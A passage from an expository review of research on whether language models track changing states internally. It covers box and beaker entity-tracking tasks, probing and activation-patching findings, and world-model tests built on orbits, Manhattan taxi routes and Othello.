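| Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1. | empty | peach, watch, apple | clock |

The text ends with "Box 1 contains the," and the model should name the peach, the watch and the apple.

A short program can produce this table for any sequence of operations. Researchers can compare a model's answer with the last row. As a stricter test, they can also check whether the model's activations after each sentence contain the corresponding row. A model that passed this stricter test would have a running record of the boxes.

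### Beakers and rooms

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) was an influential early attempt to read changing states from a model's activations. It used BART and T5, two small models in which an encoder reads the whole text in both directions before a decoder produces any output. The activation for an early word can therefore reflect later sentences.

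Each example in their first dataset, Alchemy, describes seven beakers of colored liquid and then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix them. For each beaker, the researchers averaged the activations for the words that give its initial contents, such as "the first beaker has 2 green." They fitted a linear probe to predict from this average what the beaker contained after the instructions.

The second dataset came from TextWorld, a program that generates text-based games with rooms, doors, chests and keys. Here the probe labeled statements such as "the chest is locked" as true, false or unknown. TextWorld records what is true in the game, but not what a player could know from the text so far. The researchers therefore trained another BART model to predict the facts from the text, and labeled a statement as unknown when that model was unsure. The reference labels are less exact than they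 seem because they depend partly on that model's predictions.

The table shows the percentage of entities for which the probe got every fact right, and the percentage of whole states with no errors. The researchers fine-tuned the models, meaning they trained them further, on each dataset's texts. The two rows without pretraining on general text show the best scores from several model sizes.

| Model or guess | Alchemy, beakers | Alchemy, whole states | TextWorld, entities | TextWorld, whole states |
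|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, pretrained and fine-tuned | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| T5, pretrained only | 74.1 | 4.3 | 94.3 | 38.9 |
| Fine-tuned only | 62.8 | 1.5 | 81.2 | 14.4 |
| Random weights | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Guessing that nothing changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |

The two measures differ so much because a whole state counts as correct only if every part of it is correct. If a probe is right about each of seven beakers 75.5% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all seven right 14% of the time. Pretraining clearly helps, since without it the Alchemy probe does no better than guessing that nothing changed.

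Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, later found that most of the Alchemy score came from easy cases. In 62.7% of cases, the beaker's contents were the same as at the start. In another 24.9%, the beaker started with liquid and ended empty, which an instruction such as "Drain the fourth beaker" is enough to show. The probe was right in 86.8% of these two kinds of case, but in only 3.1% of the rest.

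The original error analysis for BART fits this. Whenever the probe was wrong about a beaker, it had predicted either the initial contents or an empty beaker. The probe seems to have learned little beyond telling untouched beakers from drained ones. A BART decoder trained to write out the final state got 53.5% of whole states right, compared with 7.6% for the linear probe, so the representations may contain information that a linear probe can't read. But the decoder is a large network and could be doing much of the tracking itself.

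Li, Nye and Andreas also tested whether changing the activations changes what the model writes. They took two texts that start with the same beakers, where one text drains the first beaker and the other drains the second. They copied the activations for the second beaker's description from the text that drains it into the other text. If the model treated both beakers as empty after this change, its next instruction shouldn't use either of them. For T5, 75.4% of instructions met this condition, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two original texts. The activations therefore affect what the model writes. But both texts involve draining, so a simple "empty" marker for each beaker would be enough to explain the result.

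### The box task

Kim and Schuster designed the box task to remove such shortcuts. Each scenario has twelve random operations and seven boxes, which hold up to three objects each. There is no operation that empties a box regardless of what it holds. The objects are named with everyday nouns such as "book" and "brain," so the model can't rely on an object's usual place, as it might by guessing that eggs are in a bowl. They asked about every box at the start and after every operation, for 7 × 13 = 91 questions per scenario.

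Like earlier work, *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) reports accuracy separately for each number of operations that affected the box in question, because a model can answer correctly by copying the initial description when no operation has touched the box.

GPT-3 and Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, mostly repeated each box's initial contents. GPT-3.5 did better and was still right more than a quarter of the time after seven operations on a box. The GPT-3.5 models had trained on large amounts of computer code, which may have helped because programs often change the values of variables. T5 could learn the task almost perfectly from examples, but only if it had been pretrained on ordinary text.

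These tests examine only the models' answers, which could come from a running record or from searching the text after the question is asked. Kim and Schuster note that people would struggle to remember the contents of all seven boxes, but that they themselves had no trouble when they could reread the description. A transformer can access every earlier token, so it may not need to keep a running record either.

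### No running record

Tang and colleagues looked for a running record in CodeLlama-13B, a 2023 model trained heavily on code, and in the larger Llama-3.1-70B. They wrote "the apple is in Box 0" instead of "Box 0 contains the apple," so the models couldn't answer by copying the text that followed the same phrase earlier.

They fitted a separate linear probe for each of 100 objects. These global probes predicted which of the seven boxes the object was in, or that it wasn't in any. A second set, the local probes, predicted only whether the object was in the box the question was about. Both sets used the activation at the final "the." In the example above, the clock's global probe should predict "Box 2," and its local probe should predict "no."

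Each text mentions only about a tenth of the objects, so a probe could score well by labeling every object absent. The researchers therefore also calculated accuracy on the mentioned objects alone. For CodeLlama, the global probes stayed below 0.3 in every layer, compared with about 0.12 for guessing. The local probes reached nearly 0.9. Other probes accurately detected whether the text had mentioned an object at all.

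Most of the mentioned objects are in other boxes, so a local probe that always answered "no" would be right more than 80% of the time. This makes the 0.9 less impressive, and recall and precision are more informative. The local probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box (recall), and 57% of the objects they placed in the box were actually there (precision).

The researchers also fitted probes to the box numbers in the earlier sentences, to see whether the model tracked each box's contents as the text went along. Accuracy was again high, at 88%, but recall was only 29% and precision 13%. The contents of a box therefore become much easier to read once the text reaches the question about that box.

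The model could also build up a state layer by layer at the final token. In the example, Box 1 first contains the peach, then the peach and the watch, and finally the peach, the watch and the apple. If the model applied the operations one after another, the earlier contents should be easiest to read in earlier layers. Instead, they were easiest to read in about the same layers as the final contents, and could be read less accurately. The researchers conclude that the model gathers the relevant objects in parallel when it is asked the question.

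A model can give a correct answer, and have activations from which a probe can decode the final state, without ever having represented the states in between. It is like a shopkeeper who keeps every receipt but adds them up only when someone asks for the balance, so there are no earlier balances to check.

The evidence for this has limits. The researchers fitted the probes to about 5,000 texts, so each object appeared in only several hundred, and a global probe had to learn seven locations from them. The local probes did better with similarly few positive examples, so a simple shortage of data is a less likely explanation for the global probes' weaker results. A linear probe on a single activation would also miss a record that is nonlinear or spread over many tokens, such as the pairwise links that Qin and colleagues found.

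A bigger concern is that the models were often wrong. With the prompts used for probing, CodeLlama named the exact contents of a nonempty box between 2% and 29% of the time, depending on the number of operations. Llama-3.1-70B, which showed the same pattern in its activations, was right between 26% and 56% of the time when empty boxes were included. The researchers restricted the test of earlier states to texts for which the model had answered correctly, but a model that does the task reliably might still work differently.

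### How objects enter and leave a box

To find out how the models handle a "put" operation, Tang and colleagues traced which attention heads affect the answer. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that copy information from earlier tokens. In CodeLlama, four groups of heads form a chain:

1. In the sentence about a box, heads attach the object's place in the text to the box number.
2. When the same box number appears in the question, other heads find its earlier mention and retrieve that place.
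3. More heads pass the place on to the final token.
4. In later layers, heads go to that place in the text and copy the object's name.

An intervention shows that the chain carries an object's position in the text rather than its name. In the first text, the apple is in Box 1 and the jade is in Box 2, and two later sentences put the map in Box 3 and the photo in Box 1. In the second text, Box 1 contains the second object in the list (an orange) and the first object put into a box (a pear). The researchers copied the middle-layer activation at the final token of the second text into the first. The model then tended to name the jade and the map, which have those positions in the first text but aren't in Box 1.

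Earlier researchers had found this kind of lookup for boxes whose contents never change. The model mostly reuses it for "Put", so an added object is another entry to find, and the model doesn't have to update anything.

A "remove" operation can't work this way, because the object's name is still in the text and the model has to avoid copying it. Tang and colleagues found that adding a removal to the text made most of the mentioned objects more likely answers, but the removed object much less so, which pushed it down the ranking. The effect was weaker but still present even when the removal concerned a different box from the one in the question.

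The researchers then fitted probes to classify each pair of object and box as absent, present or removed. The probes could detect the removal at both the object's name and the box number. The model often named the removed object again when the researchers erased this information at the object's name, but not when they erased it at the box number. The model therefore seems to tag the object as removed without using the information about which box it came from.

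This shortcut is harmless in the original box task because each object is in only one box. Tang and colleagues predicted that it would cause errors in three situations that the task doesn't include, and tested 300 texts for each. The last two columns show how often the model wrongly left out the object.

| Situation | Correct answer | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the text removes the hat from Box 0 | The hat is still in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
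| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill, and the text removes the pill from Box 0 | A pill is still in Box 3 | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0 | The peach is in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

The two-pill case is the clearest. An instruction to remove a hat from a box that doesn't contain it is odd, and a reader might reasonably assume the writer meant the other box. Some of the omissions may also be unrelated to removal, because CodeLlama often leaves objects out. In texts with a single "put," it usually named either the original objects or the new one, but not both. However, erasing the removal tag at the best layer brought the pill back in 73% of CodeLlama's failures and 74% of Llama's, so the tag probably caused most of these failures.

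The prediction about the peach fails for Llama-3.1-70B, which made almost no such errors. The larger model must somehow take into account that the peach was put back. A tag that only suppresses the word wouldn't allow this. Even so, these predictions are a strong test of the proposed mechanism, because the researchers derived them from the model's internals and the original task would never have revealed the errors.

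### Networks that combine the steps

Some transformers work out changing states across their layers. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained small GPT-2 and Pythia models on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. The models had to give the correct order after every rearrangement.

The researchers expected that a model might apply one rearrangement per layer, but found no sign of this. Their models had learned to combine neighboring rearrangements first. Take three cards in the order A B C and these four swaps:

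| Swap | Order afterward |
|---|---|
| First and second cards | B A C |
| Second and third cards | B C A |
| First and second cards | C B A |
| Second and third cards | C A B |

The first two swaps together move the first card to the end, and so do the last two. A network can work out both combinations at the same time in one layer, then combine the results in the next. Moving the first card to the end twice turns A B C into C A B. Each further layer doubles the number of swaps covered, so 100 swaps need seven layers (2⁷ is 128).

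If a model works this way, a probe at layer l should read the correct order after about the first 2ˡ rearrangements, but not after later ones. Probe accuracy did rise roughly exponentially with depth, and replacing activations gave the matching pattern. Some models used a variant that first computed whether the total number of swaps was even or odd, which rules out half the possible orders. These models generally did worse on sequences longer than those in their training data.

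Even these networks don't simulate the cards one swap at a time. Their early layers contain combined rearrangements, such as "move the first card to the end," rather than orders of cards, so a researcher who looked only for intermediate orders there would miss most of the computation. By the last layers, though, the activation at each step contains the correct order at that step, so researchers can check these models' record row by row.

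Tang and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how the texts refer to objects. "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1" names the apple, so a model can find the apple's location by searching for its name. But a model can identify the cards in "Swap the first and second cards" only from their previous order. Training probably matters too. Li, Guo and Andreas trained their models to output the state after every step, which a model trained on ordinary text rarely has to do. They leave open whether models use the same method for situations described in natural language.

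A variant of the box task from Kim and Schuster could help separate these explanations. It includes operations such as "Move contents of Box 2 to Box 5," which don't name the objects, so a model can't handle them by searching for an object's name and reading off the last box mentioned with it. GPT-3.5's accuracy on this variant quickly approached chance as operations accumulated, and when T5 was trained on it, nearly all of its errors involved such operations. Applying Tang and colleagues' probes to a model that does well on these texts might reveal a running record.

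Current models still have trouble when a state depends on a long chain of earlier ones. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tests variables that change up to 64,000 times. In the easier tasks, each change assigns a stated value, as in "x = 4," so only the latest assignment matters. In the harder ones, a change depends on the current values, as when x increases by 5 or swaps values with y. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models did well on the easier tasks but fell to chance on the harder ones somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. These results are consistent with the models being better at finding the latest relevant statement than at updating a state, but the test doesn't examine their activations.

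The same study trained several types of small network from scratch. The transformers didn't fully learn the swapping task, even at the lengths they had trained on. The recurrent networks did learn it at those lengths, and their accuracy on the easier tasks stayed perfect on far longer sequences. Unlike transformers, recurrent networks have a built-in place for a running record, a fixed-size state that they carry from each token to the next.

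### Tracking objects in stories

*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) used short stories about someone tidying a room, which are less like a puzzle than boxes full of unrelated objects. For example, Sophia puts a key in a basket, notices a photo there, moves the key to a box and then moves the photo to a bag. The question is where the key or the photo ends up.

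The researchers gave the same kinds of story to 48 people, who had up to 40 seconds to read each one. When people had to name the location, accuracy fell from 87.2% for the simplest stories to 65.0% for the most complex ones they saw, which had three objects. Accuracy didn't depend significantly on how recently the story had mentioned the object.

For the smaller models, the researchers compared the probabilities of two continuations, only one of which had the character pick up the object from the correct place. Chance is 50%, and the Pythia models' accuracy rose from 53.5% with 70 million parameters to 89.6% with 12 billion. The 410-million-parameter model was already about as accurate as people choosing between two options, who averaged 79.3%. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, both from 2024, were close to perfect at every level of complexity. Replacing the objects with made-up words or unlikely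 things, such as a volcano, changed accuracy by no more than 3 percentage points, so the models weren't relying only on where a key usually goes.

CodeLlama could produce these results without keeping a running record. In the published example stories, the correct answer is always the last place where the character put the object, so a model could find the latest sentence that moves the object and copy the destination. This method would also work with made-up words. In some of the simplest examples, the wrong continuation mentions a place that isn't in the story, so recognizing a repeated word would be enough.

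The comparison with people is also uneven because a transformer has the whole story available when it answers. Drożdż and Heilbron acknowledge that a model's outputs can't show what method it uses. Their results do show that a model can correctly report where things are at the end of an ordinary text without being large or specialized in code, contrary to what the box task had suggested. But Pythia's training data included some code, so the study can't show whether a model could learn to do this without seeing any code.

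### Writing the state down

In everything described so far, any state the model tracked had to be in its activations. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) explain in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* why this makes it hard for a transformer to keep updating a state. Information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. If a new state depends on the old one, the model has to compute it in a later layer, so a long series of updates eventually runs out of layers. Combining the steps in pairs only postpones this. A state computed in a late layer is also unavailable to the early layers at the next token.

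Written-out reasoning avoids this problem. If a model writes "Box 1 now contains the peach and the watch," the state is stored in text that becomes part of its input, and the next update can start again from the first layer. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the context as a form of memory for intermediate states and finds that written reasoning makes state-tracking tasks easier. Tang and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning also helps by dividing a long text into shorter stretches. In CodeLlama, the later an operation comes in the text, the less accurately a probe at the operation's box number predicts what it did to the object.

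It also makes checking much simpler, because a researcher can compare each written state with the corresponding row of the true table without fitting a probe. For the boxes, a program could do this and find the first wrong line.

Even when a model's written record is correct, the model may not use it. Mozer and colleagues asked a version of Gemini 3 that reasons in writing to think of a number between 1 and 100 and to respond to guesses with "higher" or "lower." In its reasoning it chose 42, and it correctly answered "lower" to a guess of 60. When the next guess was 42, it answered "lower" again. A researcher could test whether a model uses its record by intervening, as with a probe. They could edit one line of the reasoning to put the watch in Box 4 instead of Box 1, then check whether the model's later lines and final answer match the edit.

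## What does physics supply that these references lack?

Six properties of the orbiting planets affect what a researcher can conclude from a score, and the box task shares more of them than any other language domain does:

1. The reference is exact, meaning that any error in it is tiny compared with the model's errors.
2. It is complete, meaning that it describes the whole state and not just one attribute.
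3. It is independent of the training text, so the model can't have read the answer.
4. A law of change gives the next state from the present one.
5. Researchers can create new cases, even ones that never occur, and calculate the right answers.
6. The domain supplies its own coordinates or unit of error, so the score doesn't depend on the researcher's choice.

| Property | Orbits | Places | Dates | Colors | Layouts | Boxes |
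|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Complete | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Independent of training text | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Law of change | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| New cases with known answers | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Own coordinates or unit | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |

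Places fail on independence because Wikipedia lists the coordinates of most towns, and web pages also list dates and color codes. A model that has memorized these can do well on a probe without having inferred anything from how people write about a town. Memorization can badly distort a test; Millière and Buckner cite evidence that GPT-4 did much worse on programming-contest problems missing from its training data. Orbits get a "yes" only because researchers trained those networks from scratch on positions, with no forces in the data, whereas language models are trained on textbooks that state Newton's law.

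A year of death is exact, but it only roughly dates a person's life. CIELAB describes average vision, and its three numbers specify how a patch looks but not the range of colors that people call "green." Calendar arithmetic gives the month six months after August, but there is no law for calculating the year a composer died from the year of birth.

The last row has no "yes". Kilometers are a natural unit for places, but someone still has to decide how many count as far. *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models classify pairs of places as close or far, using a cutoff set by the researchers. For places in the UK, most models called many of the "close" pairs far, as if their own cutoff were much shorter. When the question became multiple choice, the models' cutoff moved to 92–94% of the researchers' cutoff. For durations, a researcher can measure the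 gap between two values in days or on a logarithmic scale. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* compares such options and warns that different shapes often get very similar scores. For boxes, the researcher chooses whether to count each correct box or only states in which every box is correct.

The boxes match the orbits on these entries. But Newton's law gives an answer for any masses and distances, while the rule for the boxes is unclear in odd cases, such as removing a hat from a box that doesn't contain it.

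### What a known law makes possible

Suppose a planet circles a star at distance 1 and speed 1, in units where the star's mass times the gravitational constant (GM) is also 1. Something then pushes the planet forward, so that its speed jumps to 1.2. Newton's law implies that

1/a = 2/r − v²/GM

where r is the planet's distance from the star, v is its speed and a is half the length of its orbit. Here 1/a is 2 − 1.44, or 0.56, so a is about 1.79. The circle becomes an ellipse that takes the planet out to a distance of 2.57, and each trip takes 15.0 units of time instead of 6.3. A researcher can calculate this for a planet that has never existed, and then check whether a network predicts the same path. There is no similar calculation for where Milan would be if Italy's history had gone differently.

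Vafa and colleagues also used the known law to check the forces that their orbit transformer had learned to output, by searching for a formula that fit them. The transformer had predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999, so its position errors didn't reveal a problem. But for two of the five samples of solar systems, the search returned F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) and F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂)), neither of which matches the known law.

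To check that the search itself worked, they applied it to a simple predictor that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities. This predictor estimated each force from the two most similar states in its training data. The search recovered Newton's law for all five samples.

This control makes it hard to attribute the transformer's failure to the search. The researchers' suggestion that the transformer used a different law for each sample is less certain. The simulated planets have at most a thousandth of the sun's mass, so whichever of the two formulas contains the planet's mass is nearly constant. The search may have found almost no pattern in the transformer's answers, in which case the five formulas describe poor predictions rather than five laws.

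Vafa and colleagues also gave three reasoning models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the size of the force at 10 of them, without saying that these numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other moments were poor, even though Newton's law was surely in the training data of all three. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models have since replaced all three.

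Liu and colleagues attribute part of the original transformer's failure to how it received the positions. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 tokens with randomly initialized vectors, so the network had to learn which positions were next to each other. After training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from these vectors with an R² of only 0.86. A network that represents a planet's distance imprecisely can't calculate a force that depends on the square of that distance. Liu and colleagues' own networks received continuous coordinates, and one of them represented the force almost perfectly. The original result is therefore evidence about only one way of training a transformer.

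### A street map with impossible streets

Street networks have no force law, but they have exact states and a rule for moving between them. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on routes between the pickup and dropoff points of real Manhattan taxi rides. Each route consisted of a start, a destination and a series of directions such as "N" or "SW." The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

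The transformers passed the usual tests. Nearly 100% of their next turns were legal, and a linear probe identified the current intersection more than 90% of the time. But legal moves can be easy to produce. The researchers describe a version of Connect-4 with columns 1,000 spaces high, in which a player who ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

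They therefore devised a stricter test, called sequence compression. Two routes, such as north then east and east then north, can end at the same corner. If they also have the same destination, the same continuations are legal after both, and a model with a correct map should accept those continuations in both cases. A model trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 out of 1, and one trained on random routes scored 0.50.

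The researchers also reconstructed a map from the second model's routes. It contained streets with impossible directions and streets that would have to pass over others. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors can't explain the impossible streets.

The weakness affected the models' routes when the researchers forced detours. The model trained on shortest routes produced valid routes 99% of the time without detours, 69% when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with other legal turns, and 8% when they replaced 10%. The model trained on random routes performed well until they replaced three quarters of its turns, when its rate fell to 74%.

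In 2026, *World Modeling in Transformers* examined the random-route model's activations and came to a different conclusion. The activations identified 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers edited the position encoded in the activations. When the taxi was one turn from its destination, they subtracted the average activation for its current corner and added the average for another corner where a different turn was correct. The model chose the turn for the new corner in 93% of 200 cases. It never chose that turn without the edit, and did so in only 8% of cases when the edit used random corners.

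According to this study, the model has learned a good map but sometimes misidentifies its current location. The representations of different intersections overlap, and the signal for the current one weakens on long routes to distant destinations, which were rare in training. The representation of a wrong intersection can then become the most active. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal after every turn, the share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

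They also found that a low compression score doesn't mean a model has confused two locations. In all 146 pairs of routes they examined, the shared corner could be correctly identified from the activations after both routes, although 94 of these pairs failed the test. Moving the destination farther away lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.17, but the corner remained just as easy to identify.

The reply is convincing for the random-route model, though it doesn't fully explain the score of 0.69 after the repair. It is not convincing for the other two models, where no more than 17% of intersections reached the 90% mark, so the original verdict of a poor map still seems right for them.

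Better training also helps. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained an ordinary transformer on the random routes for six passes instead of one. It then scored 0.65 on compression and produced valid routes 85% of the time when three quarters of its turns were replaced. Also training the transformer to predict its own next activation raised these figures to 0.71 and 95%. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports gains on both kinds of test from training a model to predict several turns ahead.

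The compression score also depends on a cutoff, because the original study counted a turn as accepted if the model gave it a probability above 0.01. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) avoids such cutoffs by searching for sequences that make a model fail.

### Equivalent tests for language

Compression tests consistency by comparing a model's answers with one another. Each of the language domains allows a similar test, often without the researcher needing to supply any coordinates.

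For places, the distances a model gives should fit on one map. Three cities are a weak test, because any three lengths form a triangle as long as none is greater than the other two combined. Ten cities have 45 distances between them, but 17 numbers are enough to fix their arrangement on a flat map, so a model is unlikely to be consistent by accident. A test of three places is more informative if the model also gives directions. If B is 3 km east of A and C is 4 km north of B, then C must be 5 km from A, in a direction 37 degrees east of north.

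Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, ran such a test on 1,024 invented places. They trained a small Qwen model on sentences giving the distance and direction between pairs of places, then tested it on pairs left out of training. The average error in distance was 0.11%. They also took places three at a time and, without using a probe, found that the distances and angles between the model's activations for them closely matched those on the map. This shows that a language model can assemble a map from statements about pairs, but this one was trained on exact figures for 80% of all pairs, which ordinary text never provides.

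In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained a transformer on seven geometric tasks about 5,075 real cities, such as giving distances and angles, without showing it any coordinates. Its activations formed a recognizable world map. Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and trained the model further on one task at a time. Training on angles improved the model's results for the new cities in all the tasks, but after training on distances, it could use the new cities only for distances.

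A few distances to known cities are enough to locate a new one, so the model had the information it needed. It failed to connect that information to its map. A probe on the original cities could not have revealed this failure.

Intervals between dates should add up. If a model puts Mozart's death 36 years before Beethoven's, and Beethoven's 70 years before Brahms's, it should put Mozart's 106 years before Brahms's. This test checks only whether the dates are consistent, since a model that placed all three deaths a century too late would also pass.

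If we rotate an invented layout by 90 degrees, changing every "north" in the description to "east," every "east" to "south" and so on, the answers should rotate by 90 degrees too. A model that stores only links between pairs of objects could also pass this test, so success wouldn't show that the model has a map, but failure would be informative.

For boxes, the compression test applies almost unchanged. Putting the watch into Box 1 and removing the jar from Box 2 gives the same contents in either order, so the model's later answers should also be the same. Researchers can also define an operation that the model has never seen, such as moving everything to the box with the next number, and calculate the result. Such tests are well suited to finding errors like CodeLlama's tendency to lose an object that a text removes and then puts back.

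In the Manhattan study, Vafa and colleagues tried the compression test on language models with puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a unique answer but scored only 0.21 on compression. When two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave inconsistent answers about which further statements were possible. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and the later findings about Manhattan are a reason not to read a low score as proof of a bad internal state.

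### More than one correct description

Even in physics, a poor match can mean that the researcher looked for the wrong variables. A planet's position and velocity determine its future path around a given star, and so do the size, shape and orientation of its ellipse together with its place on the ellipse. Calculating the size of the ellipse from position and velocity involves dividing and squaring, which a linear probe can't do. A network could therefore represent one complete description and do badly on a probe for the other.

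For example, Liu and colleagues' network with accurate forces had an R² of only about 0.9 for the ellipse. Someone who probed only for forces would have ranked their ellipse-fitting network lower, although it predicted positions more accurately.

Games have the same problem. Vafa and colleagues cite work on the board game Othello in which probes gave different results depending on whether the researchers labeled pieces by color or by whether they belonged to the player whose turn it was. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert between the two, but the conversion flips every label on alternate moves, and a weighted sum can't do that. With boxes, a researcher can similarly ask where each object is or what each box contains.

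A model may also arrange its representations by what it needs to predict. In the Manhattan model, activations are more similar between intersections with the same legal turns than between neighboring intersections. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) describes a network trained on small grids whose representations of locations also cluster by possible moves instead of position. Comparing distances between such a model's activations with distances on a map would give a low score, even if the activations encoded the exact location.

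The best reply is to compare predictions after a change. When the planet's speed jumps to 1.2, every correct description, whether it uses velocities or ellipses, implies that the planet will travel out to a distance of 2.57. A network that only continues the curve through the planet's last hundred positions would get this wrong, because most of those positions belong to the old circle. The researcher can detect the error without knowing what variables the network uses.

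Vafa and colleagues designed a test that requires only judging whether two states are the same. For Othello, they gave every board state a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the transformer further on 100 labeled examples. They checked whether it gave the same label to different games that had reached the same board, and different labels to different boards. After many repetitions, the transformer scored 0.70 on the first measure and 0.62 on the second, where 1 is perfect.

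Training on Othello made the transformer far better at new tasks that depend on the board. It could learn to tell which color had more pieces with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a transformer with no earlier training on the game. Yet the untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84 on the test, which would suggest that the training didn't help or even hurt. The test doesn't require choosing variables, but it evidently misses some of what a network has learned.

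To intervene inside a model, however, the researcher has to choose which direction in the activations stands for "at this corner." In the Manhattan model, edits based on average activations worked in 93% of cases. Edits based on a linear probe's weights worked in at most 59%, even though the probe could identify the corner 98% of the time.

The idea of changing one thing at a time also poses a difficulty. On the account of causation that Millière and Buckner describe, one variable directly causes another if changing the first would change the second while all other variables stay fixed. But what stays fixed depends on which variables are on the list. A push that changes only the planet's velocity in one description changes both the size and the shape of its ellipse in the other, even though the planet follows the same path in both.
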